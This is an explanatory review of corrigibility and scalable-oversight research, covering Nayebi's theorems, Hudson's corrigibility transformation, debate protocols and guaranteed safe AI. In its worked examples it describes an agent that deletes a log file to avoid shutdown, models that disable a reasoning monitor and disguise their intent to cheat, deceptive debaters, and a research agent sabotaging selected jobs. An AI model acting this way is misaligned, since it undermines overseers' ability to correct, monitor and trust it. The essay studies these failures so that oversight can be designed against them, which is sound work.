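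Two steps of the proof also rely on an unlisted premise about the environment. The proof sets U₂ to zero whenever the agent waits, on the grounds that waiting doesn't disable the switch. But the human may then approve the proposed action, which may itself disable the switch, as a software update for the control console might. In the later version, Nayebi notes that an agent would be penalized under both U₂ and U₄ for proposing a flawed sensor, so waiting doesn't always keep U₂ at zero. The side-effects step similarly assumes that some true message brings the impact penalty to zero, but no message can do so if the human approves an action that changes something on the auxiliary list.

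### A corrigible agent that does harm

An agent that waits for approval protects people only if someone is willing to refuse. Nayebi proves this with an example in which an action is worth −2, a shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything. The agent truthfully proposes the action, waits for approval and then carries it out. It meets every requirement that applies to a single round, but the human is worse off by 2.

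Two further premises exclude this case:

- **Vigilance:** the human presses the switch whenever she would expect the action to be worth less than a shutdown, given what she has seen and what the agent has told her.
- **Caution:** the expected value of shutting down at the start is zero or more.

Both premises are needed to avoid a loss in the example. A vigilant human would refuse the action but still lose 1 from the shutdown. If the shutdown were worth 0 but she kept approving everything, she would lose 2. With both premises, Nayebi proves that the expected value of U₅ is at least zero.

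The design still assumes that the human judges well, but its claim about benefit now depends on that assumption, rather than its claim about deference. This is an improvement because if the supervisor turns out to be careless, the agent still waits for her, and her employer can train or replace her. In the original game, the robot would have stopped asking her before then.

Vigilance is also weaker than the original premise in one respect, because the human has to act sensibly only on the information she has, and this makes the guarantee weaker too. If an action is worth +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −90 in the other, and she can't tell which case she is in, its expected value is 0.09, so a vigilant human approves it. She must also be vigilant for every observation and message that can come up, which is hard for someone who reviews hundreds of proposals a day.

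### Average error in the abstract, maximum error in the theorem

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent has the exact heads and optimises them perfectly. Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. The model error ε_model is the largest difference between the learned total and the true total over all histories, where a history is the complete record of a round, including the true state of the world. The control error ε_ctrl is the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best possible expected total. The probability that the agent acts unasked, shuts itself off, lies or causes a side effect is then at most

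(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

With the example weights, the first factor is about 3.01. If the agent optimises perfectly and the learned total is never off by more than 0.001, the probability of failure is at most about 1.2%, a bound that a developer could use.

The difficulty is that ε_model must cover the error in every situation, however rare. Suppose that the learned deference head is exactly right except in one situation in a million, where it swaps the scores for waiting and acting unasked. Its mean-squared error is only 0.000004. But in that situation the learned total is off by 2 × 2 = 4, so ε_model is 4 and the bound on the probability of failure is about 48, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. An agent that relies on this head will also act unasked whenever the situation arises.

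The abstract's claim that the guarantee holds if each head is "learned to mean-squared error ε" is therefore much stronger than the theorem. But the proof needs less than it assumes. It uses the maximum error only to bound the average error over two sets of histories, those the trained agent produces and those the corrected agent would produce. Developers could estimate both averages by running the two agents and comparing the heads' scores with careful human judgments. They would have to do this for the finished agent, because training partly selects for policies that exploit errors in the heads. This premise is still much easier to meet than accuracy in every possible history.

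Another problem is that Theorem 2 defines the control error, ε_ctrl, as the shortfall in the true total rather than the learned one. An agent within 0.00978 of the best true total can act unasked in at most 1% of rounds, because each such act lowers that total by at least 0.978. This holds however bad the learned heads are, so the bound doesn't need the model error, ε_model. All the difficulty then lies in ε_ctrl, which nobody can measure without knowing the true heads. It makes more sense to measure the shortfall in the learned total, which the agent optimises. The same argument then works with ε_ctrl + 2ε_model in place of ε_ctrl + 4ε_model, and the bound depends on the accuracy of the heads.

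### Several rounds and a very short-sighted agent

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to T rounds, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per round. It also covers agents that create other agents, which was the fourth of Soares and colleagues' requirements. Nayebi meets this requirement by definition, since the action for creating an agent copies the five heads into it. A robot that assembled a second robot from spare parts would not necessarily copy the heads into it.

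With more than one round, a violation now may bring the agent more reward later. The proof allows for the worst case, in which a single choice changes every later reward from its minimum to its maximum or the reverse. The largest possible effect is

ε₀ = 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

and the theorem requires each of the three margins to exceed it.

This condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is very small. The impact margin Δ₃ is always smaller than α₄. The sum in ε₀ contains four weights at least as large as α₄, so ε₀ is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ). Δ₃ can therefore exceed ε₀ only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which requires γ < 1/9. Δ₁ must also exceed ε₀, which requires α₁ to be about twice α₄ and lowers the limit on γ to 1/11. An agent with that discount factor gives a reward two rounds away less than 1% of the weight of a reward now. The planning agent in the grid-world experiments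 on impact penalties used a discount factor of 0.996.

The first version's proof gives a limit of 1/3 when c is 1. Nayebi gets this figure by raising α₄ and comparing how fast Δ₃ and ε₀ grow. But α₄ must stay below α₁, α₂ and α₃, so those weights have to rise with it, and each adds to ε₀.

Setting c to 1 is also the most favourable case, because every side effect then incurs the full penalty. If U₄ averages over 30 yes-or-no measures and an action changes one of them, the penalty is 1/30 and the limit on γ falls below 1/241. The later version suggests rounding small penalties up to a fixed step or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up makes the agent treat a trivial change as a serious one, and a threshold lets it make small changes without penalty.

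For larger discount factors, Nayebi proposes reward clipping, a common technique that caps the reward in each round. Clipping reduces ε₀ because it limits what the agent can gain later, but it can also shrink the margins, which are differences between rewards in a single round. With the example weights, a round of honest, harmless waiting is worth about 3.01, and the same round with a side effect is worth about 2.01. If designers cap the reward at 2, both are worth 2 and the agent no longer has a reason to avoid the side effect.

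No cap can fix this for a discount factor γ of 1/2 or more. If rewards lie between −K and K, two of them can differ by at most 2K, so no margin can exceed 2K. The worst-case effect on later rewards is 2K × γ/(1 − γ), which equals 2K at γ = 1/2 and grows with γ. Designers could clip only the task reward, which would leave the margins intact, but that reward contributes only 0.001 of the 5.031 in the sum.

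The proof's pessimism about later rewards is justified, because a far-sighted agent with these heads can have an incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose the heads give no reward once the agent is off, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent foresees that its operator will shut it down if it waits this round, but that one unauthorised action, such as deleting a log file, would remove her reason for doing so. Waiting earns it 3.01 and then nothing. The unauthorised action loses it at most 3.01 now, but allows ten further rounds of waiting, which are worth 17.6 after discounting. It deletes the file, even though deference is its highest priority, because staying on lets it collect the reward for deference repeatedly.

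At γ = 0.05, the later rounds are worth only about 0.16, so the agent accepts the shutdown. Designers could instead keep rewarding the agent after a shutdown as if it were still waiting. They would then have to choose a shutdown reward neither too low nor too high, which is the balancing problem Soares and colleagues started with.

### How the failure bound grows

Suppose that the discount factor is 0.05, so that the example weights satisfy every condition. The probability of at least one failure in T rounds is at most

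ε × (1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀)) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where ε is a total error, equal to ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ). Here ε₀ is about 0.53 and the sum of the three fractions is about 6.41. The last factor grows about twentyfold with each round:

| Rounds | Last factor | Total error needed for a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.0074 |
| 5 | 168,421 | 0.0000009 |
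| 10 | about 540 billion | 0.0000000000003 |

The theorem excludes nothing unless the total error is below about 9 in 10 million for five rounds, or about 3 in 10 trillion for ten. A bound of 1% would require errors a hundred times smaller. The bound is proportional to the error, as Nayebi says, but it also grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The growth arises because the theorem measures control error by total discounted reward from the first round onwards, so misconduct in later rounds barely changes the total. An agent that behaves perfectly for nine rounds and acts unasked in the tenth loses at most about 0.00000000001 of its total. A planner that close to the optimum would normally count as flawless, yet it could break the rules in the tenth round every time. A discount factor closer to 1/11 would slow the growth to about elevenfold per round, but ε₀ would then use up nearly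 all of the margins.

A stronger premise would solve this problem. If the agent is nearly optimal from each round onwards, and not only when measured from the start, the last factor becomes T. Ten rounds would then require a total error below about 0.016. The planner would have to perform well in every round it reaches, but people would want that from a corrigible agent anyway. The limit on the discount factor would remain.

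Theorem 3 also covers a gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). If the agent commits no failures, the probability that the loss ever exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Nayebi correctly describes this as "strictly bounded away from 1", but for a level of 0.9 the bound is 67% for one round, 92% for five and 96% for ten. The guarantee is therefore consistent with people usually losing most of their control.

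### The net-benefit clause

According to the last part of Theorem 3, people do at least as well with the agent as they would if they shut it down at the start. The result uses g, the lowest expected task value in any round without a failure. Nayebi writes that the resulting limit on error is non-vacuous if g is at least B, which is defined as the largest possible task value. Since g can't exceed B, the condition holds only if they are equal, so every round without a failure must have the largest possible expected task value.

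Even when g equals B, the permitted total error is zero, because it is a fraction with g − B in its numerator. The clause therefore guarantees a net benefit only for an agent that makes no mistakes and always achieves the best conceivable outcome.

The cause is a single pessimistic step, in which the proof compares the agent with an immediate shutdown and allows the shutdown to be worth as much as B in every round. Caution doesn't help, because it puts a lower limit on the value of a shutdown and the proof requires an upper one. If a shutdown is worth exactly zero, the same argument works with g in place of g − B. With g = 0.5, B = 1 and five rounds, the permitted error is then about 3 in 10 million, which is above zero but still tiny, for the reasons in the previous calculation.

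The single-round version in Theorem 2 doesn't have this flaw. With the same values of g and B, it guarantees a net benefit as long as the total error is no more than about 0.11.

### What separate heads achieve

Despite these problems, the design usefully limits how much task reward can count against obedience. Developers commonly train language models on a single learned score that combines helpfulness, honesty and obedience, and nothing in such a score prevents a sufficiently attractive task from outweighing obedience. In Nayebi's design, the best possible task outcome adds at most 0.002 more than the worst, while acting unasked subtracts at least 0.978. Even the prospect of curing cancer wouldn't outweigh that penalty, as long as the cap on task reward holds and the agent isn't looking far ahead.

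The five heads are still added into one number, so the protection comes from what they measure and how much weight they have. Keeping them separate also lets developers test each head on its own. If an agent lies, they can check whether the truthfulness head scored the lie wrongly or the agent failed to follow a correct score, which would be harder with a single combined score.

Nayebi also acknowledges in the first version that the design moves the risk of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, "into data coverage and evaluation quality". In that version, Nayebi proposes ways to build each head for a language model. For example, the deference head could use the probability that the model assigns to a stop signal, and the truthfulness head could check statements against retrieved documents. Nayebi expected such signals to work for short chats and considered extending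 them to agents that use tools for hours an open task. The revision leaves out these proposals and instead presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate.

For a single round, the theorem replaces a vague worry about an agent's motives with questions about the accuracy of four safety heads, which developers can at least investigate. The remaining work is harder than an ordinary machine-learning problem, which is what the first version calls it. Ordinary machine learning aims for a low average error, but these heads have to be accurate in the rare situations that an optimiser is most likely to exploit. The theorems also cover only agents whose heads are intact. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every hacked agent, whether it will ever misbehave.

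### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) handles the discount factor differently. It constructs a corrigible version of almost any goal. The new agent is completely myopic, with a discount factor of zero, but its immediate reward is a prediction of how well an action would serve the original goal in the long run. It can therefore act on long-term plans without a long-term interest in staying switched on.

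The method first gives the agent an explicit choice with every action, which is to accept or refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown. Refusing costs nothing. Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking action a in state s and refusing updates. The new reward is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates

and the same without the bonus δ if it refuses. The agent thus receives credit as though it had refused the update, plus a little extra for accepting it.

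In Hudson's example, a robot must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, but it can first detour to a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if nothing stops the robot, the detour is worth 9, and the robot has a 50% chance of receiving a request on the direct route. If the robot has to obey requests, the direct route is worth only 5 under the original goal, so it takes the detour and presses the button. After the transformation, accepting requests earns 10 + δ on the direct route and 9 + δ on the detour, so the robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

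Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible if the original one places no value on its own survival. The agent also performs as well as the original until someone requests an update, provided that people and surroundings respond to its actions the same way whichever goal it has. The proof doesn't assume that the human is rational or that the original goal is good.

The construction assumes that the agent always loses something by blocking updates. If the button were on the direct route, the agent would lose nothing by pressing it and would have no reason not to. Hudson therefore says that the people who build the update channel must ensure that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting it. Designers also need a list of the actions that would create incorrigible agents, to ensure that any agents the original agent creates are corrigible too.

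In practice, a learned component called a critic has to estimate Q, so the premise about accuracy is needed again. In the example, the robot takes the detour if the critic overrates it by more than 1 relative to the direct route. If blocking requests lowers Q by only 0.01, an error just over 0.01 is enough. The theorem holds even if disruption lowers Q only slightly, but with a learned critic, the reduction must exceed the critic's errors in every situation where disruption is possible. The critic must also learn what happens when the agent refuses updates, so during training Hudson lets the agent's choice to accept them take effect only some of the time.

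Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, without training them, by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intent to cheat. When the models were told to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat in 92% of runs, because the transformation doesn't change the original goal, and the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts.

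## Debate and the replacement of a failed assumption

A reward model or a truthfulness head learns from people who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Telling them apart gets difficult once an AI system writes contracts or software too long for its supervisors to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second AI system should point out the flaws and that a person should decide which of the two is right. The paper's theorem assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Experiments showed how much the theorem's guarantee depended on that assumption, and later theorems replace it with conditions on the argument itself.

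### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Two AI systems, usually named Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess that last claim, even if they had never thought about passports before the debate.

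Debate can also settle questions that no judge could answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). She must also say how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

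Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory (memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length), however long it takes. The judge needs only polynomial time. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge could settle only the problems in NP, those where a correct answer comes with a proof she can check herself. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

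The theorem requires a judge who answers the small final question correctly. This is a weaker requirement than in the off-switch game, where the human had to know the value of a whole action. The theorem also requires an honest debater who can find and defend the winning line of argument with a reasonable amount of computation. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can't generally tell which half is wrong without counting the primes in it. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues informally express the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds.

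### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater keeps shifting the meaning of a word, the opponent can question a saved copy of that debater, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now under discussion. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are wrong somewhere, though neither can find the mistake.

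Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them, and encryption relies on how hard they are to find. Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that the number is prime. She argues that it has no factor below some number X, and none between X and the number's square root, which is as far as anyone needs to look. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the process on smaller ranges and factor the number. So he has to guess, and if Alice chooses X well, he is right half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that he is still following the false claim is about one in a million, and the debate needs about a thousand rounds to narrow the range to a single number.

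The judge can't simply rule against long arguments, because an honest debater may also need one that fails if any step is wrong. A dishonest opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether or not there is one, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step she checks looks right.

Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to distrust the factoring argument, because it looks so unlike an honest proof. They had more trouble with the physics debates. A dishonest debater could assume a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer was right, and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong, then repeat the procedure. Eventually some of the assumptions would be false, nobody would know which, and together they would make a false answer easy to defend. Honest arguments didn't look much better. Two of them, less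 than half written out, already contained about 30 claims each, and the largest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is either small enough to search for flaws or "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws".

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the search by making Alice write out every step. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions however large T is.

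Obfuscation fails here because Bob can recheck each step. To defend her claim about RSA-2048 by elimination, Alice would have to check about 10³⁰⁸ candidate factors in writing.

People don't all answer a question the same way, so another version of the protocol works with probabilities. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Each step goes as follows:

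1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes, for instance 3/4 for "this study has a clear flaw".
2. The debaters jointly generate a random number, which neither can control, and use it to draw an answer with that probability.
3. Bob either lets the step pass or stops the debate and objects.
4. If he objects, human raters answer that one question many times. Bob wins if their share of yes answers is too far from 3/4, and otherwise Alice wins.

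If Bob never objects, the answer drawn at the last step decides the debate.

This version assumes that if people's probabilities changed by at most δ on every question, the probability of the conclusion would change by less than K × δ, for some small number K. If a conclusion needs 100 independent yes answers and the probability of each drops from 100% to 99%, the conclusion's probability drops to 37%, so K must be more than 63. The number of human answers required grows with K². Even for K close to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, although that number doesn't depend on the argument's length. A sharper proof could probably reduce it.

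The main drawback is that Alice must be able to write out her full honest argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this human-checkable version can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short. The debaters then have to explore it selectively, by splitting claims into subclaims, and the obfuscation problem returns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may overstate how well debaters can predict human judgments.

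### Estimating instead of objecting

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) go back to splitting claims, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. A program draws an answer with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
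2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The program draws one combination and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
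5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes grow by a factor ρ each round.

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob gives her overall claim a probability of 0. He gives each subclaim "there is no factor in this range" a probability of 90%, and adds that exactly one of the ten is false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in step 4. She then has to pick a range and bet against his 90%. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. She could beat Bob only if she knew more than he does about where the factor is.

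The theorem covers debates with d rounds of splitting. An honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in a sense defined below, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an Alice who is always right earns at least 0.000244. One who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.000220 plus η, so η has to be below 0.000024 for honesty to pay.

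Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2³𐞥/η². With ten subclaims (q = 10), the factor 2³𐞥 is about a billion, and with 99 it is about 10⁸⁹. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has, so we must also assume that training will find him.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

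Stability limits the combined effect of small errors in the subclaims on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

Suppose we want to know whether most of 99 studies support a drug, and each study's result has a 1% chance of being wrong. For comparison, the last row shows a proof that needs all 99 of its steps.

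| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Largest chance of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 studies support the drug | 50 | 2 | 2% |
| 66 studies support it | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| 50 studies support it | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 99 | 99% |

In each row, ρ is the number of subclaims Alice says are true, divided by the number that would have to be false.

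The revised paper of July 2026 reports that the main theorem of an earlier version was wrong because that version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

The new premise is weaker than the one it replaces in an important respect, because an honest Alice needs only one stable argument for the true answer. The old premise required the honest side to find the flaw in whatever argument a dishonest opponent chose, so the opponent could make the premise false. If Alice has no such stable argument, she loses the debate even though she is right, and people go without a correct answer instead of accepting a false one.

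But stable arguments are much the same as the robust ones that Barnes and Christiano were already willing to trust in 2020. Debate still cannot handle long arguments in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for empirical evidence. An honest Alice must also know the answer to each subclaim, but an expert can be right from long experience without being able to break the reasons down for a layperson.

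### Checking stability during the debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob can check the stability premise himself. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ from those answers with a standard optimisation method, without knowing whether any of them is true. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

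If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, Bob picks one of those 66 claims at random. If most of the studies don't support it, at least 17 of the claims are false, so he picks a false one at least 25% of the time. With a limit of ρ = 4 and five rounds of splitting, he catches a false answer in at least 1 debate in 4⁵ = 1,024. About 3,070 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability, whereas checking every branch would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, human judgments.

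This guarantee holds for each question separately, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Bob's honest strategy also no longer depends on how Alice plays. Li and colleagues further prove that stability is unavoidable if asking people questions is the only way to learn about human judgment. If every step of an argument has a ρ of at least 4, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 922 answers for five rounds.

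With these numbers, the guarantee depends more on the judge, whose answers the theorem treats as correct. If she makes random errors on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice will lose about 31 of the 3,070 debates. The theorem guarantees only about three losses for a dishonest Alice. Several independent judges could reduce the random errors, but not the mistakes they all tend to make.

### Experiments with people and models

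*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested simpler forms of debate. A strong AI model solved programming and logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged the solutions. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

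*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the experimenters arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one side did not improve it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

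Judges who chose correctly between two claims 57.6% of the time are far less reliable than the judge the theorems assume. However, they had to assess a whole debate, and the theorems need a judge to be reliable only about single small steps. Carro and colleagues also mention two 2026 experiments that used debate to train models. Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that accuracy on maths problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

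None of these experiments measured stability. Researchers could measure it by having models break realistic questions into subclaims and calculating ρ for the resulting arguments.

### A safety case with a blank box

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true for debate to make a real system safe. Its hypothetical system is an agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The developers reset the agent after each job.

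| Premise | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| The debaters don't hold back good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | Early ideas, but no reliable method |
| The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments | A mathematical proof, which the sketch expects from prover-estimator debate |
| Arguments on the relevant questions are stable | Left blank |
| Human judges make no large systematic errors | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
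| A few errors can't cause serious harm | An analysis of how the agent could do damage |

The last premise is necessary because debate limits only how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions per job, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a research project takes 20 bad actions. The agent then averages five bad actions per job. If bad actions occurred independently, 20 in the same job would be rarer than one in a million. But the same average allows an agent that behaves perfectly in three jobs out of four and takes 20 bad actions in the fourth. The developers keep training the agent while it works, partly to prevent this, but they would need evidence about each job, not only about the average.

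Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They propose it mainly as a guide to what researchers should work on next.

### Debaters with preferences of their own

So far the debaters have cared only about winning. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) also gives them a slight preference about whether the human ends up with the right answer. They answer in turn, each hearing the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise they present evidence, the human chooses an answer, and the debaters who backed it share the credit.

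Sornwanee assumes that every agent knows the truth, so obfuscation can't arise, and that each agent correctly predicts how later agents will respond. There are only two possible answers, and the human doesn't account for agents selecting their evidence.

Suppose the truth is slightly easier to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong. With two agents, the truth wins a tie, so if the first lied, the second could tell the truth and take all the credit. Both therefore tell the truth. With three agents, the majority wins. If the first lies and the second tells the truth, the third gets half the credit either way, so it lies because it prefers the human to be wrong. The second foresees this and lies too. No debate takes place because all three give the same false answer.

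Sornwanee proves that this pattern holds in general: the agents tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. If the truth is instead slightly harder to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses, so two well-meaning debaters would both lie. Designers would therefore have to know the direction of two effects that may both be tiny, and whether the truth is easier or harder to argue for may vary from question to question.

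## Guaranteed safe AI and its world model

Debate can produce a false answer if the judge makes a mistake. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems, replaces the judge with a program that checks each action the AI proposes against a mathematical description of the world. The program allows an action only if there is a proof that the action is safe. The proof holds whatever the AI's goals are and however it works inside, so it doesn't require accurate reward models or honest debaters. But the description of the world must include everything dangerous, and critics doubt that anyone can write one that does.

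### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a guaranteed safe AI system into three parts. The world model describes what the AI's outputs would do to its surroundings. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

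Advocates of guaranteed safe AI compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The advocates argue that testing alone can't give AI a comparable safety record, because testers can always miss a serious failure.

The 2024 proposal draws on a 2023 paper by two of its co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, the earlier plan starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips. Engineers would first build simple sensors and processors with physics-based proofs that they work as specified, then combine them into larger systems. Early products might include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips with a remote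 off switch.

The 2024 paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
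| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A system can rank high on the scale for proofs and low on the scale for world models. If a Level 10 proof relied on a Level 1 world model, which is a trained simulator nobody can inspect, the proof would be rigorous about the simulator but might not hold in the real world.

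### A tank that must stay below 50°C

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank. The contents become more useful as they get hotter, but they are dangerous above 50°C.

The world model is a single equation. The room is at 20°C, and each minute the tank loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature T and the room's. The heater adds u degrees, and everything else, such as draughts, adds or removes up to 1 degree:

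T′ = T − 0.1 × (T − 20) + u + w, with w between −1 and 1

The specification is that the tank is never above 50°C at the end of a minute. The verifier approves a heater setting only if the highest temperature the equation allows is within the limit:

0.9T + 2 + u + 1 ≤ 50

At 49°C, for example, the AI may add up to 2.9 degrees.

The proof works one minute at a time. If the tank is at 50°C or below, then with the heater off it will be at most 45 + 2 + 1 = 48°C a minute later, so the verifier can always approve at least one setting. Every approved setting keeps the tank within the limit for another minute, when the same argument applies again. The AI can aim for 49°C each time, and the tank will stay between 48 and 50°C.

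People can check this proof in a minute, so the verifier is at Level 10. The specification is at Level 3. The world model is also at about Level 3 if engineers who know the tank have audited the equation. It would reach Level 4 only if someone proved that the equation follows soundly from the laws of physics.

The difficulty is now in the equation and in the number 50. The proof assumes that w never exceeds 1, that the thermometer is right, that the heater adds what the AI tells it to add, and that the contents are harmless at 50°C. In exchange, it assumes nothing about the AI itself, so engineers can swap in a more capable system and keep the proof, and they can investigate the tank without understanding a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect this to save money, because developers can reuse a world model for each new AI system, whereas they would have to repeat a thorough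 set of tests.

### Proofs about a simplified world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the proposal, quotes and answers the most detailed objections, which Andrew Dickson raised. He argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that even a good model would need detailed data about the initial state of everything relevant.

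Dickson also doubts that success with software is much evidence that similar guarantees are possible for physical processes. Engineers obtained a guarantee that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed and not fail because of bugs. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the software. He adds that customers have no simple way to tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof. He therefore doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesisers, strong guarantees that drones will never hurt anyone, or chatbots proven never to misinform.

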